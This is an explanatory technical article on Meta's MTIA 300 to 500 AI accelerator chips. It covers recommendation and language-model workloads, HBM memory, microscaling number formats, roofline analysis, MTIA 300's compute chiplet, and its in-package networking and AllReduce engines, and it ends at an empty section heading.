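# Meta's MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500 chips: architecture and performance scaling

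## Background on Meta's chips, their workloads and the terms of a chip specification

The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) is a family of AI chips that Meta develops with the chip company Broadcom for its own data centres. The accelerator does a neural network's heavy arithmetic, while an ordinary processor, the host CPU, runs the rest of the server. On 11 March 2026 Meta described four new generations, MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, only one of which was in production use at the time. *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), a post by five Meta engineers, reports a 4.5-fold increase in memory bandwidth and a 25-fold increase in peak compute from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500.

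| Chip | Main purpose | Status on 11 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | In production |
| MTIA 400 | General: generative AI and recommendation models | Laboratory tests finished, data-centre deployment in preparation |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment scheduled for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment scheduled for 2027 |

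In a newsroom statement the same month, Meta said that MTIA 400, 450 and 500 could handle all its workloads and that it would use them mainly for generative AI inference. However, Meta's engineers prioritized generative AI inference only when designing MTIA 450 and 500. They developed MTIA 400 from MTIA 300 as demand for generative AI grew, and kept the earlier chip's ability to run recommendation models.

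### Recommendation models and generative AI

Meta uses two families of AI models, and each needs both training and inference, which makes four categories of work. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, using a large set of examples. Inference runs the finished model for users.

A recommendation model ranks posts, videos or advertisements for a particular person. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip*, a paper that Coburn, Tang and colleagues presented at the computer architecture conference ISCA in June 2025, describes a funnel of such models. A retrieval model cuts millions of candidates to between 10,000 and 100,000, an early-stage ranker keeps hundreds of these, and a late-stage ranker picks what the user sees. Retrieval takes one to ten million operations per candidate, and late-stage ranking takes 200 million to two billion. By comparison, a language model with 70 billion parameters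 needs roughly 140 billion operations for each token, the word or fragment of a word that it processes as one unit.

Most of a recommendation model's size comes from its embedding tables. Numerical inputs, such as a user's age, go straight into ordinary neural-network layers. Other inputs, such as the identity of a post, are categories with an enormous number of possible values, and for these the model keeps a table with one row of learned numbers per value. For each prediction, the model looks up a few rows and combines them. The ranking models in the ISCA paper take up 100 to 300 GB, about 90% of it embeddings, and newer designs that process a user's history as a sequence reach 2 TB. In an August post on MTIA 300's network, Meta (2026) reported that the tables hold over 99% of the parameters in some models.

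Tables of that size do not fit on one chip, so engineers spread them over many accelerators for training and give each accelerator a different share of the examples. Each accelerator then needs rows stored on others, which the chips exchange in an AllToAll, a step in which every chip sends data to every other chip. The ordinary layers also need an AllReduce, which sums the chips' proposed weight changes and gives every chip the result. Engineers call these joint steps collectives. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026), Meta's paper on the communication software for MTIA 300, reports that AllToAll exchanges with messages of unequal size take up most of the communication time, and that training runs need hundreds of accelerators. Meta contrasts recommendation training, in which chips spend their time waiting for one another's data, with the training of large language models, which needs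 enormous arithmetic throughput.

Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and most discussion of it in connection with these chips concerns language models. Inference on a language model has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, liken prefill to training, since both process many tokens in parallel and are often limited by the speed of the arithmetic units. Decode cannot process the tokens of one answer in parallel, so for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again, and it does only a little arithmetic with each weight.

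It also has to read the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token so that the chip need not recompute them. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value and the last for the two bytes of a 16-bit number. For Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models, the cache comes to 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000, beside 140 GB of weights. Every user has a separate cache, so four users with contexts that long already need more memory for their caches than the model needs for its weights.

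Training and inference also place different demands on a network. A training run lasts weeks and moves large blocks of data, so the number of bytes per second the links carry matters most. In inference, a user wants an answer within seconds, and decode sends small messages between chips very often, so the delay of each message matters more. Ma and Patterson expect newer models to worsen both the memory and network problems. For example, mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but all the blocks have to stay in memory, usually across several chips.

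### Memory, compute, heat and network figures

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the compute silicon in the same package. Its capacity determines how much of a model, and how many users' caches, a chip can hold. Its bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read or write that memory. MTIA 300 has 216 GB of HBM and 6.12 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Wccftech's *Meta 'Sprays Out' Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*, so reading the full memory once takes at least 35 milliseconds. HBM is expensive, and Ma and Patterson show that its price per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, while the price of DDR4, a standard type of memory, roughly halved between 2022 and 2025.

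Peak compute is the number of floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) that a chip would perform with every arithmetic unit busy on every clock cycle. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second. A peak figure means little without its number format, because a chip usually performs more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits. For MTIA 300, SiliconANGLE (2026) gives 1.2 PFLOPS in the eight-bit format MX8.

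Thermal design power, or TDP, is the heat in watts that the cooling must be able to remove. SiliconANGLE gives 1,700 W for the most advanced of the four chips. The previous generation, MTIA 200, had a TDP of 85 W. Engineers use TDP as a ceiling when they design racks and cooling, but it is a weaker guide to everyday consumption. MTIA 200 typically drew 65 W, and after six months in production Meta cut the power budget of its racks by nearly 40%.

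The specifications give separate bandwidths for the scale-up and scale-out networks. A scale-up domain is the group of chips joined by the fastest links, usually within one rack, and the slower scale-out network connects these groups. MTIA 300 has a scale-up domain of 16 chips, with up to 1 TB/s for each chip inside the rack and 200 GB/s between racks. MTIA 400 has a scale-up domain of 72 chips. Meta counts traffic in one direction only, but some vendors add the two directions together, which doubles the figure for the same link. Comparing figures between companies therefore requires checking which convention each one follows.

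### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. BF16 uses 16 bits, eight of them for the exponent, which gives it the same range as the usual 32-bit format but much less precision. FP8 uses eight bits and comes in two variants. One has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and represents values up to 448. The other has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits, and represents values up to 57,344 less precisely.

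The standard four-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. The weights of a neural network are often far smaller than 0.5 and would round to zero. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines formats that address this problem. It was written on behalf of seven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and AMD, through the Open Compute Project, an industry body for shared hardware designs. In an MX format, each block of 32 numbers shares one scale factor, a power of two stored in eight bits. The chip stores each number in its short format and multiplies it by the scale factor to recover the value.

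A block of 32 four-bit numbers with its eight-bit shared scale takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. With eight-bit numbers, the block takes 264 bits, or 8.25 per number. Meta calls these formats MX4 and MX8; in the specification they are MXFP4 and MXFP8. The shared scale adds little arithmetic, because the hardware multiplies the short numbers in two blocks and adds up the products before applying the two scales once at the end.

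The method loses precision. Suppose, for example, that the largest number in a block is 0.05. The specification's conversion rule takes the largest power of two not above it, 1/32, and divides by 4, the largest power of two that the four-bit format can hold. The scale is therefore 1/128. Dividing 0.05 by this scale gives 6.4, which the format cuts to 6, and this converts back to about 0.047. A value of 0.001 in the same block becomes 0.128 and rounds to zero. One unusually large number can thus cause small numbers in its block to round to zero, so a chip's peak four-bit performance is useful only for models that tolerate such errors.

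### The roofline rule

Peak compute and memory bandwidth each set a limit on speed, and a simple formula shows which one applies. It depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads from or writes to memory:

attainable FLOPS = the smaller of peak FLOPS and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The roofline model is named after the shape of its graph, which slopes upwards while bandwidth is the limit and is flat once the program reaches peak compute. The corner is at peak FLOPS divided by bandwidth. For MTIA 300 in MX8, that is 1.2 × 10^15 divided by 6.12 × 10^12, or about 196 operations per byte. A program that performs fewer operations per byte than this is memory-bound, and one that performs more is compute-bound.

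Memory bandwidth heavily limits decode for a single user. A weight in MX8 takes up about one byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition before fetching the next. At two operations per byte, MTIA 300 could reach about 12 TFLOPS (0.012 PFLOPS), around 1% of its peak. Doubling the peak compute with the same memory would not produce tokens any faster, but doubling the memory bandwidth would double the rate. Switching from MX8 to the shorter MX4 format also helps, because it nearly halves the bytes per weight, so the same memory delivers almost twice as many weights per second.

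Operators can move up the slope by batching, which means running many users' requests together so that the chip reads each weight once for all of them. On the figures above, about 100 simultaneous users would bring the work on the weights up to the corner. Batching does not reduce reads of the key-value caches, because each cache belongs to one user. Patel and Singh conclude that the attention step, which reads the cache, stays memory-bound at any batch size.

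In common settings, prefill is compute-bound and decode is memory-bound. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, shows some exceptions in simulations. Prefill moves towards the memory limit with very short prompts, which give it too little work per weight, and with very long ones, because the attention step puts more pressure on memory. Large batches move decode towards the compute limit, and with 256 requests in a batch, the proposed decode chip was slower than a simulated Nvidia H100.

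The roofline is also an upper bound, and real programs fall short of it, so *RooflineBench* (2026), a benchmarking tool for language models on small devices, uses hardware limits measured on the device itself. For Meta, the bigger problem is that the formula covers traffic between a chip and its own memory but leaves out traffic between chips. Recommendation training loses much of its time to traffic between chips, so a chip with a high roofline can still train these models slowly.

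### MTIA 100 and MTIA 200

Meta built two generations of chips before MTIA 300, both for recommendation inference. It first called them MTIA 1 (or v1) and MTIA 2i, and later renamed them MTIA 100 and MTIA 200. Work on MTIA 100 began in 2020. Joshi's *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* reports that Meta planned a full rollout for 2022 but decided against wide use, so the chip was largely an experiment by the time Meta introduced it to the public in *MTIA v1* (2023). Meta deployed MTIA 200, which it revealed in April 2024, on a large scale.

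Neither chip has HBM. To save money and power, the designers chose LPDDR5, a low-power version of ordinary DRAM, and put a large block of fast memory (SRAM) on the chip. On MTIA 200, the SRAM holds 256 MB and delivers 2.7 TB/s. The DRAM holds up to 128 GB but delivers only 204.8 GB/s, a thirteenth as much. The design therefore works as long as most of the data a model needs at any moment is already in SRAM. Coburn and colleagues were able to serve from SRAM over 95% of accesses in the ordinary layers and 40 to 60% of embedding lookups. One proposed change to an advertising model would have made its working data too large for the SRAM and cut throughput by 90%, so the engineers chose a different change that improved the model about as much.

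For the models Meta had launched on MTIA 200, Coburn and colleagues report a total cost of ownership, which covers buying and running the hardware, on average 44% below that of GPUs, the general-purpose accelerators that Nvidia and AMD sell. That saving means roughly 1.8 times as much work per dollar. Across nine production models, work per dollar ranged from 1.33 to 2.1 times the GPU figure and work per watt from 0.8 to 1.21 times, so the advantage came mostly from cheaper hardware and hardly at all from electricity. One of Meta's five most important recommendation models started at half the GPU's work per dollar and reached 1.8 times only after eight months of changes to the model and its software. These are Meta's measurements of its own chip, though its engineers did split live traffic between MTIA 200 and GPUs in the same regions and compare the results, including advertising revenue.

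The 44% figure is for recommendation inference on MTIA 200. Some coverage of the March 2026 announcement, such as remio's *Meta Deployed MTIA Chips Weeks After Signing Its Biggest NVIDIA Deal Yet*, attributed it to MTIA 300, which has a different memory system and is mainly for training.

Accounts differ on how widely Meta used the older chips. XPU.pub's *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* describes MTIA 200's deployment as limited, while Meta counts hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in production. The two accounts are easier to reconcile given the chip's size. A server with 24 MTIA 200s performed about as well as one with eight GPUs, so 300,000 MTIA 200s would replace about 100,000 GPUs.

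MTIA 200 could not serve language models. Coburn and colleagues tried a small one, Llama 2 7B, and found that prefill met their limit of 600 milliseconds to the first token, but decode missed their limit of 60 milliseconds for each later token. The roofline explains why decode was too slow. The model occupies 13.4 GB at 16 bits per weight, and reading that much at 204.8 GB/s takes 65 milliseconds alone. At MTIA 300's bandwidth, the same read would take a little over two milliseconds.

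MTIA 300 was the first chip in the family to use HBM and chiplets. A chiplet is a separate piece of silicon that designers join with others in one package to work as a single chip. With chiplets, a manufacturing defect spoils one small piece instead of a whole large chip, and each part can use the manufacturing process that suits it. According to ServeTheHome, reporting on Meta's talk at the Hot Chips conference in 2026, MTIA 300's compute die uses a 3 nm process and its input-output die an older 5 nm one. Meta emphasizes faster development, since its engineers can replace the compute, network or input-output chiplet without redesigning the rest. It says this lets them make improvements in months, where a full redesign would take years. However, data that would have stayed on one piece of silicon now has to cross between chiplets, which uses some extra energy and adds delay.

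## MTIA 300: the compute chiplet and its memory

In the MTIA 300 package, one compute chiplet does the arithmetic, two network chiplets link the chip to others, and six stacks of HBM hold the data. Meta's engineers presented the design in the paper *MTIA-3* on 30 June 2026 (ISCA, 2026). They built the chip to train recommendation models and, according to Bland and colleagues, therefore prioritised memory and networking over FLOPS.

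### The package

The compute chiplet is close to the largest die that a chip factory can print. Lithography machines pattern a wafer one field at a time, and a field measures at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². MTIA 200's die was about half that size, at 421 mm². Once a chiplet nearly fills the field, its designers can add many more arithmetic units only by moving to a denser manufacturing process or adding a second compute chiplet to the package.

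ServeTheHome's *Meta's MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the input-output die is made in a 5 nm process. The compute die's 3 nm process packs circuits more densely and uses less energy per operation, though neither name matches a dimension on the chip anymore. Arithmetic circuits benefit most from the newer process. The circuits that send signals off the chip shrink much less from one process to the next, so Meta loses little by making them in an older, cheaper one.

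The memory is HBM3E, a faster version of the third generation of HBM. The chip's six stacks total 216 GB and 6.12 TB/s, so each stack has 36 GB and about 1 TB/s of bandwidth. A stack has 1,024 data connections, so each connection carries about 8 gigabits per second. So many connections are practical only over very short distances, which is why HBM sits inside the package. The total bandwidth is consistent with figures for the next chip, MTIA 400. ServeTheHome reports 9.4 TB/s for MTIA 400, and Meta says that chip has 51% more HBM bandwidth than MTIA 300, which implies 6.2 TB/s for MTIA 300.

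Training benefits from the memory's large capacity as well as its speed. Meta trained a recommendation model with 150 billion parameters on 40 of these chips. At four bytes per parameter, the model takes up 600 GB, or 15 GB per chip if the chips share it evenly. That leaves most of each chip's 216 GB for the optimizer's records, which guide the size of each weight change, and for the intermediate results of the training examples. A chip with more free memory can process more examples at a time, so the same total batch needs fewer chips, which have less data to exchange.

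The compute chiplet has a shared cache of faster on-chip memory between the HBM and the arithmetic units. Network traffic also passes through this cache, and without a safeguard its temporary buffers would push out data that the model is about to use. According to Bland and colleagues, Meta prevents this by adding a few bits to each memory request to indicate what the data is for, and by keeping the communication buffers in a separate partition of the cache.

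### A matrix multiplication in a processing element

The compute chiplet consists mainly of 72 identical processing elements. Each has its own local memory, two small processor cores that use the open RISC-V instruction set, and several specialized engines.

A control core on the compute chiplet sends work to the elements. The host CPU puts jobs into queues called streams, and the control core starts each job once the jobs it depends on have finished. Bland and colleagues measured 2.9 microseconds for the control core to dispatch one very small job. In that time, the 72 elements could perform about 1.6 billion operations at their peak 16-bit rate, about three-quarters of the number needed to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The software therefore fuses many small steps into one large job where it can.

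To multiply two large BF16 matrices, A and B, the chip computes each number in the result as the dot product of a row of A and a column of B, multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. If a processing element fetched both numbers from HBM for every multiplication, it would read four bytes for every two operations, a multiplication and an addition. At peak speed, the whole chip would then need about 1,100 TB/s, roughly 180 times what its HBM delivers.

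The solution is to cut the matrices into square tiles and reuse each tile many times while it is in local memory. With tiles of 128 × 128 numbers, a size chosen here for illustration, the work goes as follows:

1. The element's DMA engine, which moves data without occupying the processor cores, copies one tile of A and one tile of B into local memory. Each takes up 32 KB.
2. The dot product engine multiplies the two tiles. This takes 4.2 million operations, or about 0.54 microseconds at the element's peak rate.
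3. The reduction engine adds the product to a running total. Meanwhile, the DMA engine fetches the next pair of tiles, and the element repeats these steps until it has gone all the way along the row of A and down the column of B.
4. The special function unit applies the layer's activation function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.
5. The DMA engine writes the finished tile back to the cache or HBM.

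The example needs 192 KB of local memory, including space for the next pair of tiles and a running total stored at four bytes per number. That is half of the 384 KB in each MTIA 200 processing element, according to Meta's (2024) Hot Chips slides.

The reduction engine can also combine results from different elements. If the output matrix is small, there may be too few tiles to occupy all 72 elements, so several elements can share one tile. Each works through part of the row and column, and their reduction engines pass the partial sums along and add them.

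The two RISC-V cores run the program that directs these engines and do the calculations that the element has no dedicated hardware for. Both are vector cores, so one instruction operates on a whole list of numbers. In MTIA 200, only one was a vector core, and the other handled single numbers.

### Peak compute

A processing element performs 7.82 trillion BF16 operations per second at peak, so the chip's peak is

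72 × 7.82 TFLOPS = 563 TFLOPS, or about 0.56 PFLOPS.

MTIA 200 has 64 elements that each deliver 2.77 TFLOPS at 16 bits, for a total of 177 TFLOPS. MTIA 300 is therefore nominally 3.2 times as fast. It has only an eighth more elements, so most of the gain comes from each one being 2.8 times as fast.

AI chips usually compute twice as fast with eight-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which would give MTIA 300 about 1.13 PFLOPS at eight bits. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026) reports a slightly higher figure of 1.2 PFLOPS in MX8. A clock about 7% faster would explain the difference.

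Bland and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication large enough to occupy every processing element while the chip exchanged data with others. Its speed varied by up to 1 TFLOPS, or around 0.5%, which implies that it ran at roughly 200 TFLOPS. If the numbers were in BF16, that is a little over a third of the peak. The test was meant to show that communication has little effect on the speed of the arithmetic, so the chip may be capable of faster multiplications.

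### The grid and its spare row

The 72 elements form a 12×6 grid, and a mesh network joins each element to its immediate neighbours. The mesh needs only 126 links, whereas linking every pair of elements directly would take 2,556. But data has to travel from neighbour to neighbour. A message between opposite corners of the grid takes 16 steps and competes with other traffic along the way.

The mesh also lets elements share what they read from memory. In the tile example, each element needs a new pair of tiles every 0.54 microseconds. If all 72 elements fetched their tiles separately, they would read 8.8 TB/s, still more than the HBM can supply. But elements in the same row of the grid can work on the same tile of A, and elements in the same column can work on the same tile of B. The grid then needs 12 tiles of A and six of B at each step, 18 instead of 144, and memory traffic falls to 1.1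 TB/s. MTIA 200's network already supported these multicast reads, in which one read from memory supplies several elements.

A chiplet this large is likely to have a manufacturing defect somewhere. Meta therefore adds a spare row of processing elements to the grid. If testing finds a faulty element, the manufacturer can switch off its row and use the spare one, so the chip still has 72 working elements.

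As a made-up example, suppose each element has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, and each row contains six elements. Without a spare row, all 72 elements would work in 48% of chiplets. With a thirteenth row as a spare, 83% of chiplets would have at least 12 good rows. The spare row would make up about 8% of the chiplet's elements and would raise the number of usable chiplets by about 70%. It would not help with defects in parts that have no spare, such as the control core.

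### What training required

MTIA 200 runs recommendation models that are already trained, whereas MTIA 300 has to train them. Training starts with the forward pass, the same calculation that inference performs. It then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change, and an optimizer applies the changes. These two extra steps explain most of the differences between the chips.

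| | MTIA 200 | MTIA 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing elements | 64 | 72 |
| Peak matrix arithmetic at 16 bits | 0.18 PFLOPS | 0.56 PFLOPS |
| Matrix to other arithmetic | 32:1 | 16:1 |
| Eight-bit format | INT8 | FP8 |
| Main memory | LPDDR5, up to 128 GB | HBM3E, 216 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.2 TB/s | 6.12 TB/s |
| Operations per byte at the roofline's corner (16 bits) | about 860 | about 92 |
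| Cooling | Air | Liquid |

The biggest change is in the memory. During inference, a chip can discard a layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. In training, it must keep many of them until the backward pass reaches that layer. The data of a training run is far too large for the on-chip memory that allowed MTIA 200 to use slow DRAM. MTIA 300 uses HBM, which has 30 times the bandwidth and 1.7 times the capacity of MTIA 200's DRAM. The corner of the roofline falls from about 860 operations per byte to 92, so many more kinds of work can run near the chip's peak speed.

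The new FP8 number format suits gradients, which the optimizer uses to calculate each weight's change. INT8 represents whole numbers from −128 to 127, with one scale factor for a group of them, so the largest positive value is only 127 times the smallest. That can work for a finished model, because engineers can examine its typical values and choose the scale in advance. Gradients vary much more widely and shift during training. In the FP8 variant with five exponent bits, the largest positive value is nearly four billion times the smallest.

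Training also involves a lot of arithmetic outside matrix multiplication. The backward pass goes back through the activation functions, and the optimizer performs several operations on each weight. MTIA 200 can do 32 matrix operations for each non-matrix operation, and MTIA 300 can do 16. These ratios, applied to the chips' 16-bit peaks, give about 5.5 TFLOPS of non-matrix arithmetic on MTIA 200 and 35 TFLOPS on MTIA 300. Non-matrix arithmetic thus became 6.4 times as fast, while matrix arithmetic became 3.2 times as fast.

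MTIA 300 has sorting hardware to address a problem with updating embedding tables. A popular post may occur in hundreds of the examples in a batch, and each occurrence produces a gradient for the same row of the table. If two processing elements update the row at the same time, one update can overwrite the other. Many optimizers also adjust their step size based on previous gradients, so applying a row's gradients one by one gives a different result from applying them together.

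Sorting the row numbers puts repeats next to each other. For example, the lookups 7, 3, 7, 9, 3, 7 become 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 9. The chip can then add up the two gradients for row 3 and the three for row 7, and update each of the three rows once instead of making six separate updates. Matrix engines are no use for sorting, and an ordinary processor core would be slow at it because a batch can contain millions of lookups.

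Some optimizer steps need more numerical precision than AI accelerators handle well. MTIA 300 servers have one host CPU for every accelerator, which Meta says lets the CPUs take over these steps. Bland and colleagues used a 32-core AMD processor as the host in their experiments.

MTIA 300 produces more heat than MTIA 200 because its compute die is much larger and shares a package with six HBM stacks. Air was enough to cool MTIA 200, but Meta cools MTIA 300 with liquid, which carries heat away from a small area more effectively.

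### Training performance against the H100

At Hot Chips in August 2026, Meta claimed that MTIA 300 matches GPUs in training at a competitive total cost of ownership. ServeTheHome reported this live from the talk, along with speedups of more than 1.8 times in both the forward and backward passes. In the *MTIA-3* paper, Meta compares against Nvidia's H100, according to Bland and colleagues.

The operations that run 1.8 times as fast on MTIA 300 are probably those limited by memory bandwidth. Nvidia lists the H100 at 989 TFLOPS in BF16 and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. MTIA 300 has 1.83 times that bandwidth but only 57% of the peak compute, so it should be slower on large matrix multiplications if both chips come equally close to their peaks. ServeTheHome attributes the speedups to memory and cache bandwidth together with the chip's specialized units.

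The most likely candidates are embedding lookups in the forward pass and embedding updates in the backward pass. Summing rows of an embedding table in BF16 takes about one addition for every two bytes read. At that rate, MTIA 300's HBM can supply enough data for only about 3 TFLOPS, around 0.5% of the chip's peak. Memory bandwidth also limits the H100 on this work, so its higher peak compute gives it no advantage.

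These two ratios also show what mix of work would make the two chips equally fast. Suppose an H100 spends a fraction *f* of its time on memory-bound work and the rest on compute-bound work, and ignore communication between chips. MTIA 300 would take *f*/1.83 + (1 − *f*)/0.57 times as long. The times are equal when *f* is about 0.63, so a model that spends more than 63% of its H100 time on memory-bound work would train faster on MTIA 300, and a model dominated by matrix multiplication would train more slowly. The threshold is lower if MTIA 300 also saves time on communication, or if the H100 falls further short of its peak. Meta argued in the same talk that GPUs make poor use of their arithmetic units when they train recommendation models.

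The parity claim is plausible for the models Meta designed the chip for, but it is hard to quantify because ServeTheHome's account does not name the models or say what the cost comparison includes. For MTIA 200, Coburn and colleagues reported an average saving of 44% and a range across nine production models. For MTIA 300, "competitive" could mean a smaller saving, or none. Comparing the chip with the H100 also favours Meta, since Nvidia introduced that GPU in 2022 and has since released others with much faster memory.

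## MTIA 300: networking built into the package

Chips training a recommendation model spend much of their time waiting for one another's data. *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026), which describes a network protocol that Meta developed, points out that one slow transfer can hold up the whole job. To reduce this waiting, Meta put the network interfaces inside the MTIA 300 package and added separate engines to run the data exchanges, so that the processing elements can carry on training.

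### Communication on GPUs

On Nvidia GPUs, engineers usually run collectives with a library called NCCL, which uses the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the same cores that do the training arithmetic. A multiprocessor that is summing gradients from other chips cannot multiply matrices at the same time. NCCL limits the loss by using only a few multiprocessors, as Bland and colleagues note, but communication and training still compete for them.

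Meta's August post on MTIA 300's network says that GPUs can lose over 20% of their compute throughput when they run communication and computation at the same time. A GPU that loses 20% takes 25% longer to do the same arithmetic. InfoQ's *Meta Expands Its Custom Silicon Strategy From Compute Into Networking* (2026) describes the figure as a measurement on the GPU that Meta used for comparison, but Meta's post presents it only as a possible loss and doesn't name a GPU or a test.

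In a typical GPU server, data also has to cross PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a computer's processor, accelerators and network cards, before it reaches the network. According to Meta's post, the CPU also has to mediate between the accelerator and the network. But Bland and colleagues write that with NCCL, programs on the GPU send their requests straight to the network card, so the PCIe crossing is the more certain of the two sources of overhead.

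Nvidia can also take this work off the GPU's cores. With its SHARP technology, network switches sum data as it passes through them, and its BlueField cards have processors that can run collectives. Both are outside the accelerator, whereas MTIA 300's engines are in the package and work directly on the chip's memory.

### Twelve network interfaces

Each of MTIA 300's two network chiplets has six network interfaces. Each interface runs at 800 gigabits per second (100 GB/s), so the twelve together can carry 1.2 TB/s in each direction. They use Ethernet, the standard data-centre networking technology, with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets the receiving interface write arriving data straight into the chip's memory without a processor having to copy it.

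The interfaces are identical, and Meta can cable any of them to switches in the scale-up network inside the rack or the scale-out network between racks. Its initial configuration uses eight for scale-up and two for scale-out, and leaves two spare. If Meta's models change, it can move bandwidth between the networks without a new chip. Two interfaces is a generous allowance for traffic between racks, which Meta attributes to the small scale-up domain and the needs of recommendation models. A training job on hundreds of chips spans many 16-chip racks, so much of its traffic has to leave the rack.

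Meta built an Ethernet switch called Tahan for the network inside the rack. According to Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, it handles 51.2 terabits per second and gives each accelerator 6.4 terabits per second (800 GB/s). Sixteen accelerators at that rate need 102.4 terabits per second, the capacity of two Tahan switches.

### Express doorbells

To start an RDMA transfer, software writes a request specifying what to send and where. In the classic method, it puts the request in a queue in memory, then "rings a doorbell" by writing to a special address, which alerts the network interface. The interface reads the request from memory and then the data. This works well for large transfers and long queues of requests, but no transfer can begin until the interface has done the extra read to fetch the request.

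MTIA 300 combines the two writes by having the software write the whole request to the doorbell address. The interface receives the request immediately and stores it in its own memory. Meta says this saves about 800 nanoseconds per operation.

The drawback is that each interface has a fixed amount of memory for requests and cannot move rarely used connections out to HBM, which limits how many connections the chip can keep open. Meta's communication library therefore opens connections only when a model needs them and reuses idle ones. Bland and colleagues say their workloads stay well below the limit.

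### Message engines and near-memory sums

The compute chiplet has 16 message engines in two groups of eight, placed at its edges near the cache and HBM. Each engine has a small RISC-V core, a network interface controller and a near-memory unit. The core works through a list of instructions and checks when each one may start. The controller passes transfer requests to the right express doorbell, and any engine can use any of the twelve interfaces. The near-memory unit copies data and adds up arrays of numbers.

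The near-memory units do the additions that an AllReduce and some other collectives need. One unit handles 128 bytes per clock cycle from each input, or 96 when all 16 units are busy, and together the 16 handle 2.8 TB/s. That is more than twice what the twelve interfaces can deliver, so the additions do not slow the network.

The units accept two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, and the 32-bit format FP32. They always add in FP32, then convert the result back if the data came in a 16-bit format. That conversion can lose small contributions. For example, BF16 has eight significant binary digits, so it cannot represent 257, and a running total of 256 stays at 256 however many times a chip adds 1 and stores the result in BF16. Sending gradients in FP32 avoids most of this error but doubles the traffic. Meta lists the ability to use more precise formats as one benefit of the chip's high network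 bandwidth.

### An AllReduce on four chips

The Hoot Collective Communications Library (HCCL) controls this hardware. With HCCL, the host CPU works out every step of a collective in advance, gives the accelerator a complete set of instructions, and then takes no further part in the operation.

Bland and colleagues illustrate the method with an AllReduce on a ring of four chips, A, B, C and D. If each chip has 400 MB of gradients to sum with those of the other three, HCCL divides each chip's gradients into four chunks of 100 MB.

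1. On each host, HCCL writes a list of instructions for sending chunks, receiving them and adding them up. Some instructions carry conditions, for example that an addition must wait until a certain chunk has arrived. HCCL splits the list into parts, called subgraphs, for different message engines and copies them into the accelerator's HBM.
2. The chip's control core waits until the processing elements have finished calculating the gradients, and then assigns the subgraphs to message engines.
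3. The engine's RISC-V core reads its subgraph from HBM. It prepares to receive a chunk and writes its first send request to an express doorbell.
4. The network interface reads the chunk from memory and sends it to the next chip in the ring, where another interface writes it into a temporary buffer.
5. The arrival fulfils the condition on the addition. The near-memory unit adds the chunk to the receiving chip's own copy, and the engine sends the sum onwards.

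All four chips do this at the same time with different chunks, so every link is busy at every step:

| Step | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to D | D sends to A | On arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 | Add |
| 2 | Chunk 4 | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Add |
| 3 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Add |
| 4 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 | Chunk 1 | Keep |
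| 5 | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 | Keep |
| 6 | Chunk 4 | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Keep |

For example, if one number in chunk 1 is 5 on A, 2 on B, 7 on C and 1 on D, A sends 5 to B, which adds its 2 and sends 7 to C. C adds its 7 and sends 14 to D, which adds its 1 to get 15. After step 3, D has the finished chunk 1, and each of the other chips has one finished chunk. In the last three steps, the chips pass the finished chunks round without adding anything.

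Each chip sends six chunks, or 600 MB, which takes 0.75 milliseconds at 800 GB/s. If B, C and D instead sent all their gradients to A and waited for the sums, A would have to receive 1.2 GB and send 1.2 GB back, which would take 3 milliseconds. With *N* chips in a ring, each one sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of its gradients, which is less than double for any number of chips.

A single message engine has only one core and could not keep all the interfaces busy, so HCCL splits a large AllReduce into several rings that run in parallel on different engines.

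The chips also need to synchronize their transfers. If a chunk arrives before the receiver is ready, the receiver's interface rejects it and the sender retries after a delay that grows with each failure. HCCL has a mode in which the sender waits for a signal that the receiver is ready. Signalling before every transfer would take time, so HCCL can signal only before the first one and arrange the later steps so that the receiver is always ready.

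### Bandwidth within and between racks

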